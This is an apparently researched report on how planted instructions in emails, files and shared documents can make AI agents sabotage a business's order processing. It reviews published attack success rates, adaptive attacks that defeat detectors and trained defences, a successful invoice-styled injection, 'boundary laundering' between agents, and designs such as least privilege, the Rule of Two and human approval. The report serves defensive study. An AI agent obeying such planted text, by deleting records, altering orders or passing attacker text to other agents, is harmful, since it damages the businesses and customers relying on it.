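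Sabotage is even harder to recognize because agents sometimes delete data by accident, and an investigator who finds a deleted database may assume that is what happened. The planted text may also be gone, because it was on a web page that has since changed or in an email that the agent deleted.

A business that discovers an attack may keep it quiet. Customers might leave if they learned that strangers could alter their orders, and a public account could show other attackers what works. Laws that require companies to report security breaches often apply only to personal data or essential services, so a cleaning-supplies wholesaler whose order quantities were changed may have no duty to tell anyone.

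These reasons apply more to some kinds of attack than others. When an agent wipes out a whole database, customers notice and somebody often talks about it, as in the PocketOS and Replit cases. If outsiders were regularly causing deletions on that scale, at least a few cases would probably have become public. The lack of public cases is much weaker evidence that small alterations are rare.

### Who would gain from sabotage

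Protest is the motive with the clearest example. CyberInsider reports that the person who changed Amazon Q claimed to be exposing "AI security theater", and *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) also describes the act as a warning. The claim is hard to verify, and an instruction to delete people's files doesn't fit well with wanting to protect them. Some website owners who plant destructive commands also seem to be protesting against AI companies that copy their work. Protesters usually want attention, so they are more likely to attempt a visible deletion than a small change to a price.

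A supplier or customer who wants money, by contrast, needs the system to keep running, accept the file and make a mistake in their favour. Plenty of evidence shows that people plant instructions for this kind of gain. Khodayari and colleagues found almost ten times as many instructions that promoted something as instructions that contained destructive commands. Of the promotional ones, 48 promoted a job candidate. Unit 42 found an apparently fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a real reviewing system.

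A customer of the wholesaler might try to get a lower price or a higher credit limit, and a supplier might try to get an inflated invoice approved. But their names are on the files, and instructions to an AI model hidden in white text are hard to explain in a legal dispute. Someone who wants to protect the business relationship may therefore prefer ordinary false data, such as a wrong price, which can pass for a mistake.

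A rival has no such relationship to lose and could send files in someone else's name. If the wholesaler's deliveries are late, its customers may buy elsewhere. But in a town with ten suppliers, the saboteur would take all the legal risk for perhaps a ninth of the lost business. The temptation is greater where there are only two suppliers, or where the rival and the wholesaler are competing for one large contract. The published counts contain little evidence about this motive, because a planted command to stop work seldom shows who would profit.

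Extortion is harder with a planted instruction than with ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a company's files so that criminals can sell it the key. An attacker who got an agent to delete the wholesaler's orders would have nothing to sell back unless they had copied the data first. They could instead threaten to keep sending files that jam the queue, much as criminals threaten to flood a website with traffic. The wholesaler could then switch off the AI system and have clerks type in the orders, but a company that has cut its order desk to one person would be under more pressure to pay.

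*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents with planted instructions. Such tools could lower the cost of an attack, which matters most for motives like extortion, where the attacker has to threaten many businesses to find one that will pay.

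## How often do planted instructions work on current models, and how far do training and filters help?

Criminals have little reason to build attack tools unless planted instructions still work on the models businesses use. The attack success rates that developers publish fell sharply during 2026. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5% in one test and 97.6% in another, so a rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

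### How researchers build a test

A test starts with a legitimate task, such as paying a bill that arrived by email. The researchers plant an instruction in the email with a different goal, such as sending money to somebody else, and set a rule for deciding whether the attack worked. AgentDojo, a collection of tests set in simulated banking, office, travel and chat systems, has a strict rule. An attack fails if the agent tries to obey the attacker but sends the payment to the wrong account. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) used AgentDojo and a more lenient collection, DirectInject, which counts an attack as successful if the model makes any call to the tool the attacker wanted it to use.

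The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, but researchers disagree about what to count as an attempt. On DirectInject, which used three prepared wordings, Kimi K2.6 followed the planted text in 12% of individual trials. When Zhang and colleagues used seven wordings and counted a case as a successful attack if any of them worked, the rate was 80%.

A defence also disrupts normal work, which researchers usually measure by the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes. A filter that blocked every document would reduce the attack success rate to zero, but it would also stop the wholesaler from shipping any orders.

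Fixed attacks are written before the test, while adaptive attacks are revised after the attacker sees how the system responds. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, at least one of seven fixed texts worked in 1.5% of AgentDojo cases. When people and programs could revise their texts, at least one worked in 97.6% of the banking cases they tried. Adaptation does not explain the whole increase, because the second test also pooled many more texts. Rates for stronger models were lower but also rose between the two tests, from 0.8% to 19.0% for GPT-5.5 and from zero to 14.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

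### Results for the models of 2026

Developers publish test results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of planted instructions, the first using attacks from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to find weaknesses in its other models. The attacks on Astra had an average success rate of 0.21%, down from 3.77% before. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the same 3.77% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It adds that such percentages describe results in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working system.

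The second test used 1,810 attacks that the security company Gray Swan had selected from its Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Arena. They covered coding, tool use and computer use. With Astra's safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks date from the first months of 2026, so their writers probably did not tailor them to Astra.

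Attacks succeeded against Astra about an eighteenth as often as against its predecessor in OpenAI's own test, but about a third as often in Gray Swan's. One likely reason is that OpenAI also trained Astra against an automated attacker like the one in its test. A model should do best against attacks that resemble its training, so the outside test is a better guide to attacks from strangers.

Anthropic reported lower rates for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attacks on it in a Gray Swan test succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable, because Sol's rate was 20.0% in this version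 of the test and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in the same version, and Astra's was about a third, which is weak evidence that Opus 5 is harder to mislead.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every test of planted instructions, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. But it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. Refusing a harmful request is a separate ability from resisting instructions in a document, and it matters if the wholesaler's software pastes the order into the same message as the developers' request.

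The wholesaler may not use any of these models, because a cheaper one can do the repetitive work of reading 600 detergent orders a day. The cheaper models in the adaptive tests did far worse than the expensive ones. At least one text worked in 83.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 mini and in every case on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Newer cheap models may be better. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5.

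The ranking of models also depends on the test. OpenAI's attacks succeeded slightly less often against the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), than against Sol. In Gray Swan's test, the smaller versions did worse than Sol.

### What happens when an attacker tries a hundred times

A success rate for one attempt can look reassuringly low. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

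1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.2%, the rate for Opus 5, the chance is about 18% over 100 attempts and about 86% over 1,000. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so a determined stranger could try that many times.

Published results for repeated attempts are lower than the formula predicts. The table uses figures from Schneier on Security for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and a VentureBeat report on Opus 4.6.

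| Model and test | Success with one attempt | Attempts allowed | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

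The attempts are not independent because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack always works on one task in ten and never on the other nine. The success rate is 10% after one attempt and still 10% after a thousand. Real tasks are less extreme, but attacks tend to succeed on the easy ones early, which leaves the hard ones for later attempts. Opus 4.6, for example, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without safeguards, but on a graphical interface attackers got through in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on.

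Repeated attempts can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because an attacker who sees the result of each attempt can use it to improve the next. Many businesses reveal these results unintentionally. For example, if the wholesaler automatically confirms each order by email, an attacker can see from the confirmation whether the quantity changed.

The number of successes a saboteur needs depends on the aim. One is enough to delete a database if the agent has a tool that can do it. To alter three orders a day at a success rate of 0.2%, an attacker would have to try to alter about 1,500 orders a day, more than twice as many as the wholesaler receives. A model as resistant as Opus 5 would therefore protect the wholesaler much better against many small changes than against a single disaster, provided that the attacks' success rate for small changes is that low.

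### Training, marking and detectors

AI companies can train a model to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to put system and developer instructions above the user's, and to ignore commands in material from elsewhere. A business that buys access to a model can't do this training, but it can mark outside text as data. One method, Spotlighting, uses delimiters to separate trusted text from the rest and tells the model which part to follow. A related method repeats the legitimate task after the outside text, so that the model keeps following it. Businesses can also add a detector that checks each document for planted instructions before the main model reads it.

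In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences of these and similar kinds. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that the earlier tests had used fixed attacks or weak automatic ones. They wrote programs that revised each attack in response to the defence, and ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Against these attacks, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

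Spotlighting and the repetition method each let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. In a smaller comparison, the attack programs succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

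These attackers had advantages that the wholesaler's enemies would usually lack. They had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked a detector, their program received the detector's confidence score for each version of the text. The researchers gave themselves these advantages to test whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They still recommend detectors as a limited measure against unsophisticated attackers. Most of the planted instructions found on public websites are blunt commands, which a detector has a fair chance of catching.

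Training may still help despite these results. Nasr and colleagues compared the problem to image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks had failed but training against an attacker that kept improving had produced real resistance. OpenAI's use of GPT-Red is closer to the second method, which may partly explain why recent models do better than the defences of 2025. Nobody has published an attack on Astra as thorough as the ones in the 2025 study, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. This is one reason some engineers prefer designs that do not rely on the model's resistance.

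Filters built for a particular product can make a large difference. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. For Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, none of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios succeeded. That result is encouraging, but if the scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents do, the true success rate could still be about 2%.

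### Turning text into pictures

Zhang and colleagues tried a different defence, based on how models are trained. Developers train models to follow instructions almost entirely with text, and use most training images for description or question answering. The researchers gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one as writing in an image. All six could follow either kind alone, but when given both, they followed the text 2 to 300 times as often as the image, depending on the model.

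The defence, called Pictionary, relies on this habit. Software draws all outside text in black letters on a white background and gives the model the picture instead of the text. The developers' own instructions still arrive as text. At the wholesaler, the parser would extract the words from the café's PDF as before, and the worker would draw them on a blank page for the model to read. The wholesaler would not have to retrain the model or add a detector.

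The researchers tested ten models with fixed attacks and six of them with adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks came from two programs and from seven specialists, who spent 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. The specialists submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model. The researchers then tested all six models with every text that anybody had found, both in written form and as a picture. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one text worked.

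| Model | Fixed attacks: text | Fixed attacks: picture | Adaptive attacks: text | Adaptive attacks: picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

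Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most from the defence, and with pictures it did slightly better than the much stronger Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained almost nothing against adaptive attackers. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each improved by a single case in the adaptive test, which had only 42 to 45 cases per model. The defence therefore looks most useful for businesses using certain cheap models, but a business would have to test its own model to know whether it benefits.

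The Haiku figures also depend on an instruction to act without asking for clarification. With the standard instructions, none of the reported attacks on Haiku worked, often because the model did not carry out an unclear payment. An order desk that runs without staff would probably need the instruction to act without asking.

In a direct comparison of defences on GPT-5.4, three attack texts worked in 87.5% of cases without any defence. A program that tried to find and delete planted text cut this only to 85.7%, and a detector cut it to 69.6%. A program that rewrote documents cut the rate to 12.5%, but the share of legitimate tasks the model completed fell from 99% to 87%. Giving the model pictures instead of text cut the rate to 3.6% without reducing completed work. Nobody had optimised the three texts against each defence separately, so this comparison is less demanding than the adaptive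 tests.

The method raised total costs by 26% to 55% in the measured tasks, because suppliers charge more for a picture than for the same words as text. Performance on customer-service tasks fell by about one or two percentage points. On programming tasks, two of three models did 9 or 10 points worse, because one misread character can spoil a code change.

Misreading is also a serious problem for an order desk. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to copy the text in the pictures, it got 99.4% of all words right but only 92.7% of those that contained a digit, an @ sign or the start of a web address. Opus 4.7 got every word in this second group right. At Haiku's 7.3% error rate, more than half of orders with ten such words would contain a mistake. The real share would probably be lower, because many of the errors were in long strings of digits such as account numbers, and "40" is easier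 to read. Still, a defence against altered records could introduce false numbers, so the wholesaler would want ordinary code to compare the model's figures with the characters in the original file.

Pictionary offers no extra protection when a customer sends a scan or a photograph, because the planted text is already in an image. Its benefit may also disappear as models change. When the researchers trained three open models to follow harmless instructions written in images, the success rate of attacks in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Developers who train models to operate computers by looking at the screen may unintentionally produce the same effect.

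One of the specialists' most successful texts looked like an ordinary invoice. It was short and plausible, with the attacker's request added at the end and no claim to special authority. For one combination of task and goal, it worked on all four models the specialists attacked when they sent it as text, and on three when they sent it as a picture. On Opus 4.7 it worked for four different goals, while more elaborate texts that imitated official commands often failed. This evidence comes from a handful of cases in a simulated bank, but it is worrying for businesses because real invoices also end with requests.

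### How much the tests say about sabotage

Most of the planted goals in these tests have little to do with stopping or corrupting a business. Of DirectInject's 14 goals, four retrieve private data, such as a password or an account balance. Eight send messages, move money, buy something or add a calendar entry. One deletes a file, and one changes a password, which could lock someone out of an account. None is to stop the legitimate task or change a value in the work the user asked for. The b3 benchmark has a similar balance, with one denial-of-service scenario in ten.

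Gray Swan's scenarios include the destruction of data, alongside theft, unauthorised payments and taking control of a system. OpenAI gives a single rate for all of them, so a reader cannot tell whether Astra resists deletion better or worse than theft. OpenAI publishes separate figures for destructive actions and disrupted services, but they come from a test of accidents, where the model works in office software with ambiguous instructions and no attacker. With no policy on when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of those tests and Astra in none. That result is relevant to accidents like the PocketOS deletion, but it is weak evidence of how either model would respond to a hostile email.

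The way researchers score a test can hide an attack on availability. If a detector blocks a document that contains a planted instruction, researchers count this as a success for the defence. But the document may be the café's order to the wholesaler, and if an attacker put the instruction into the café's order template to make the order fail, blocking it completes the attack.

The amount of legitimate work a model completes while under attack is a better indicator of this kind of harm. Kimi K2.6 answered all of DirectInject's questions correctly when the documents were clean. When they contained planted text, it answered correctly 76% of the time and returned an empty answer in 78 of 392 trials. The planted text was designed to make the model use a tool. Text designed to stop it from answering might do so more often, but these tests didn't include any.

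The low success rates of 2026 may be misleading for silent alteration. A model or detector can notice a request to transfer money in a document that the user only wants summarised, because the request is out of place. A false quantity in an order is harder to notice because it looks like ordinary content. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the texts that got past detectors did not look harmful, and that a detector strict enough to catch them would have blocked more legitimate documents. Watson and her co-authors found, using industrial documents, that a model that resists open commands may still accept false information. The wholesaler therefore cannot infer from a 0.2% success rate for open commands how often the same model would change an order for 40 tubs to 4.

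## Which features of a deployment make disruption more or less likely?

When a planted instruction gets past a model's training and the filters around it, the damage depends on what the rest of the system allows the model to do. The wholesaler could use the same LLM on its order desk in at least six ways.

In the drafting version, the model writes out each order and a clerk types it into the ERP system. In the form-filling version, the model fills in a form, and ordinary code checks it and books the order. This version may or may not use a document store shared across all customers' orders. The wholesaler can also use an agent, which either proposes changes for a person to approve or changes the ERP system on its own. It can also divide the work among several agents that call on one another, such as one that reads the mail, one that looks up stock and one that changes orders.

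The table assumes that nobody has added further limits, so the agents use an account that can alter every customer's orders.

| Version | Who can get text to the model | Worst permitted tool call | Records one action can touch | Can staff undo the change? | Does one job's text reach another? | Do orders stop when the model stops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The sender | None | One, through the clerk | Yes, until dispatch | No | No, if enough clerks remain |
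| Form-filling | The sender | None; code books one order | One new order | Yes, until dispatch | No | Yes |
| Form-filling with document store | The sender and anyone with text in the store | None; code books one order | One new order | Yes, once they find the affected orders | Yes | Yes |
| Agent with approval | The sender and anyone whose text the agent looks up | Any change a person approves | As many as one approval covers | Depends on the change | Yes | Yes, and also when the approver stops |
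| Agent alone | The same | Deleting or changing any order | Up to all open orders | Often only in part | Yes | Yes |
| Several agents | Anyone who can reach any of the agents | The worst that any of them can make | Everything that any of them can reach | Hardest, because changes may span several systems | Yes, and between agents within a job | Yes, and one agent can hold up the rest |

### Reasons for the judgements

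In the drafting version, a planted instruction can at worst show the clerk a wrong value. A clerk who types from the draft without opening the café's PDF will enter 4 tubs instead of 40. The wholesaler can keep up with orders without the model only if it still has enough clerks. Suppose that typing an order takes three minutes from the original file and one minute from a draft. The day's 600 orders then need three clerks without the model and one with it. If the wholesaler has kept only one clerk and the model stops, that clerk can enter only 20 of the 60 orders that arrive each hour.

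The form-filling version has no clerk, so orders stop if the model stops. But it limits what a single email can do. An attacker who wants a hundred false orders has to send a hundred emails, or get a hidden line into a template that many cafés use. Staff can cancel a false order cheaply until the lorry leaves. An email can't affect later orders, because the model starts each form afresh.

The wholesaler loses that last protection when it adds a shared document store, because one stored email can then spoil many orders. Each order is easy to correct, but staff first have to find out which ones the model processed with that email in its context.

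An agent can read other people's words even without a document store. If it looks up an order in the ERP system, it may read a delivery note that a customer wrote. The agent may also keep summaries of its earlier work. According to a passage Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, a summary of a contaminated conversation also contains the planted text, but clearing the history to remove that text deletes everything useful too.

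For agents that act alone, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, suggests looking at the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before somebody or something else has to make an independent decision. The wholesaler's agent could change all the open orders before that point. David C recommends that designers ask a similarly pessimistic question, which is what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

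The wholesaler can improve several entries in the table without changing versions. An agent that can alter only one order per email and cannot delete any is safer than one with the worker's full account, even though both act alone.

### Giving the model the sender's permissions

David C repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X. When an LLM processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. The wholesaler would not let an outsider use its ERP system, so it should not let an LLM use the system freely while reading an outsider's email.

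For example, a café can place orders on its own account and change those that the warehouse has not yet dispatched, but it cannot alter another café's order, raise its own credit limit or delete an invoice. When the café's email arrives, ordinary code uses the sender's address to find the customer number. The code then obtains from the ERP system a temporary credential that works only for that customer's undispatched orders. If planted text leads the model to request a change to a rival's order, the ERP system rejects the request. For an email from an unknown sender, the code obtains a credential that can only create an enquiry for a clerk.

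The model must not choose the customer number, because planted text could then determine which customer's permissions apply. The mail software must also verify the sender's address, because an attacker who can forge a customer's address gets that customer's permissions.

The rule is harder to apply when the model reads text from several people at once. David C does not cover this case, but a cautious designer would let the agent do only what every writer is allowed to do. If the document store supplied emails from three cafés, the agent could not change any orders, because no order belongs to all three. The wholesaler can avoid this by letting the retrieval system search only the catalogue and the correspondence of the café being served. A hostile email could then affect only the sender's account.

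The rule doesn't stop a hidden line in an order template from changing 40 tubs to 4, because the code attributes the whole file to the café, and the café is allowed to order 4 tubs. It also doesn't prevent a file from crashing the parser. It does confine an attacker to one customer's records instead of the whole order book. In AppOmni's test of ServiceNow, by contrast, the agents used the rights of the administrator who started the job.

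This is a special case of least privilege, an older principle in computer security that every program and user should have only the access needed for the job. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article for software engineers, recommends applying it by dividing an AI system's work into stages with separate permissions and by preferring read-only credentials. It also advises against letting an LLM read email, which would rule out the wholesaler's project.

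OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly and cover only the current task, and says the system that the action affects should make the final check. Its guide also shows why a list of permitted tools is not enough, using the example of an invoice agent that notices a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. The wholesaler would have the same problem with an agent that may reorder stock, if a café's email convinced it that there was demand for gloves across the whole town.

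Refused requests are also useful warnings. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

### A test of permission limits

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested permission limits in a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They ran 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. For each kind, they reported the result from the model that did worst. At first, they relied only on written instructions for the agents to refuse unauthorised requests. They then gave each agent access only to the tools for its own role, and enforced this outside the model.

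They also tested three other defences: signatures on messages between agents, a filter at every boundary between agents, and a monitor for unusual patterns of messages.

| Route of the attack | Written instructions only | With permission limits | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Documents and other tool output | 43% | 34% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 31% | 1.2% |
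| Manipulation of the coordinating agent | 28% | 16% | 3.4% |

With permission limits, no agent used a tool outside its role, but about a third of the attacks through documents still succeeded. This is probably because many attacks don't need a forbidden tool. For example, one of the attackers' goals was to corrupt the output that an agent passed on, which an agent can do within its role.

These figures come from models that were old by 2026, and Paul and Nandy warn that attackers who adapt to the defences may do better. Their totals are also inconsistent, so the direction of the defences' effect is more credible than its exact size. They report that all four defences together reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but the results for the four routes average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks.

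### When agents instruct one another

Dividing the work among agents can resemble least privilege, since the agent that reads the mail doesn't need permission to change orders. The division helps less if that agent can ask another to make the change.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens even when every agent has its own protection. The researchers built a system on GPT-5.2 with one agent to coordinate, one to query a database and one to send messages. Each used a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans its actions. The researchers asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. In the database, they had planted an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

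The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the planted line as data and kept to their plans. The coordinating agent then included the line in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats such requests as its user's instructions, so it sent Julie the summary and emailed the data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

At the wholesaler, the mail-reading agent could likewise include a café's delivery note in a request to the order-changing agent. Any text an attacker had put in the note would then carry the authority of a request from another agent.

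In a wider test with five models, protecting each agent separately still stopped most attacks. Without protection, 12.9% of attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 0.2% when each agent had its own protection, and to 0.0% when the protection also tracked untrusted text from one agent to the next. The gap between agents therefore made little difference in that test, but an attacker who knows about the gap can target it, as the researchers did.

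Paul and Nandy report that signatures, one of their defences, reduced successful attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%, because an attacker cannot forge a signature by planting text. But a signature shows only which agent sent a message. An agent misled by an email would sign the resulting request like any other, which casts some doubt on this defence.

Paul and Nandy did not run the same work with a single agent, so their study does not show how much of the risk comes from using six. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) makes this comparison more directly and reports that using several agents increased the risk from planted text and reversed some of the patterns seen with single agents. One of these was GPT-4o's apparent caution in a single-agent task that involved running code.

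Adding agents can also make a system safer if the new agents check the work. *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (2025) compares teams of coding agents. A coding agent working alone stopped none of the attacks, which came after it had finished writing. When a testing agent joined it, a single attack still succeeded 92.48% of the time with the best-performing model. A team with both a tester and a reviewer resisted attacks best, but the extra agents required more model calls and hardly improved the accuracy of the code.

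A group of agents is also easier to keep busy than a single agent. In 24% of attempts in Paul and Nandy's tests, planted text prevented the coordinating agent from ending a compromised job. AppOmni recommends dividing agents into small teams, each for one task, so that harmless agents cannot call on powerful ones. The wholesaler could let the mail-reading agent send the order-changing agent only a customer number, an item number and a quantity, with no free text.

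### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers often use two short rules to judge whether an agent is dangerous. One, from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the data and send it to the attacker, but removing any one of them prevents this theft.

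The trifecta is of little use for judging the risk of sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to send data out. Suppose the wholesaler stops its AI agent from sending email and opening web pages. A planted instruction can no longer make the agent send the price list to a competitor, but it can still make the agent delete the café's order. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *Prompt injection*, a series on his blog, that the trifecta covers only data theft and that planted instructions can cause other, "even nastier" harm.

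Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) brings in the power to change things. Until researchers can reliably detect planted instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something that persists, such as a record. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties must not work autonomously and needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

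Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled each pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that combines untrustworthy inputs with the power to change state can do harm even without access to sensitive data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, whether or not its data are private. An agent without B can therefore change things only where it doesn't matter, such as in an isolated test system. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

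Ayzenberg's reading closes most of the gap. The wholesaler's ERP system is clearly sensitive, so an agent that reads strangers' emails and changes orders has all three properties and needs supervision. But this reading also makes B and C hard to separate in sabotage cases, because any record worth sabotaging belongs to an important system. For the order desk, the rule of two then means that an agent that reads outsiders' text should not change important records without an independent check.

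| Harm | What the attacker needs | Does the lethal trifecta cover it? | Does the Rule of Two cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the price list | Planted text, access to the list and a way to send it out | Yes | Yes |
| Changed or deleted orders | Planted text and a tool that can write | No | Yes, on Ayzenberg's reading |
| A false value that a clerk copies | Planted text | No | No |
| Stopped or slow orders | A file that the system tries to process | No | No |

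Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, aimed at the most serious consequences of planted instructions. It does not claim that the rule covers everything in the table, and it lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the less serious consequences the rule leaves out. But an attacker can disrupt an order desk just by making the agent give a wrong quantity.

One of Meta's examples also protects better against theft than against sabotage. An agent can start with internet access but no access to sensitive systems, then switch to internal systems once its ability to communicate has been turned off. This would prevent it from sending data out, but any planted text it has already read stays in the session. Preventing sabotage also requires removing the agent's ability to write before it opens the ERP system.

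The rule applies to one session at a time, so it leaves open how to treat memory that carries over between sessions. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a reply on the security blog mbgsec, welcomed the growing popularity of hard boundaries, but a boundary between sessions gives little protection if text can cross it. If one agent reads mail and saves notes, and another later trusts those notes and changes orders, the two sessions together have all three properties, even though the first agent may seem harmless on its own. The wholesaler should count a saved note as a change of state and treat it as untrustworthy when an agent reads it again.

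### What a person's approval can catch

Approval works best against actions that are large or strange. A clerk who sees a proposal to delete 600 orders will probably refuse it, and may question a new contact address for a long-standing customer. A change from 40 tubs to 4 looks ordinary, so the clerk will catch it only by comparing the order with the café's file.

The content of the approval screen therefore matters a great deal. If the agent describes its own proposal, planted text can influence the description, perhaps by making it mention a phone call from the café. OpenAI advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect and the affected resource, not just the name of a familiar service. The wholesaler can use ordinary code to take these details from the tool call and display the old and new quantities beside the relevant page of the PDF.

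People may also approve from habit. If an attacker alters three orders a day, 597 of the 600 proposals are correct, and a clerk who approves everything without looking is right 99.5% of the time. Meta notes that a system can follow its rule and still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning. Neither Meta nor OpenAI gives a figure for how often this happens. The wholesaler could test its own staff by adding a few false proposals each week and counting how many the staff reject, with code that stops the false proposals from reaching the warehouse.

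If 60 orders arrive each hour and the clerk spends 30 seconds on each, approval takes up half the working day. If the clerk instead takes 90 seconds to compare each proposal with the café's file, the clerk can approve only 40 orders an hour, and 200 will be waiting after ten hours. That backlog puts pressure on the clerk to go back to spending 30 seconds on each order.

An attacker can lengthen the approval queue by sending plausible orders. Orders that arrive at night wait until the clerk comes in. Meta concedes that its rule fits poorly with background processes in which human approval is "disruptive or ineffective", and an automated order desk is such a process. Approval for every order makes most sense in a business that handles a few dozen valuable orders a day.

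### Stricter checks and stopped orders

A business with hundreds of small orders can send only the suspicious ones to a person. It then has to decide how suspicious an order must be. Suppose the wholesaler's code compares each quantity with the customer's usual amount and holds the order if the difference is too large. A clerk spends three minutes on each held order and works 600 minutes a day. The numbers of genuine orders held are invented, but they illustrate the problem:

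| Code holds an order if the quantity is | Genuine orders held per day | Clerk's time for them | Smallest quantity that passes in place of 40 | Extra held messages per day that fill the clerk's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than half or more than double the usual amount | 30 | 90 minutes | 20 | 170 |
| More than 25% from the usual amount | 120 | 360 minutes | 30 | 80 |
| More than 10% from the usual amount | 240 | 720 minutes | 36 | 0 |

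A stricter check reduces the damage an attacker can do to each order, but the attacker then needs fewer messages to delay the orders that the code holds. The strictest setting overloads the clerk even without an attacker. An attacker can also hold up all of the café's orders by triggering the check with a hidden line in the café's template that changes every quantity to an absurd number.

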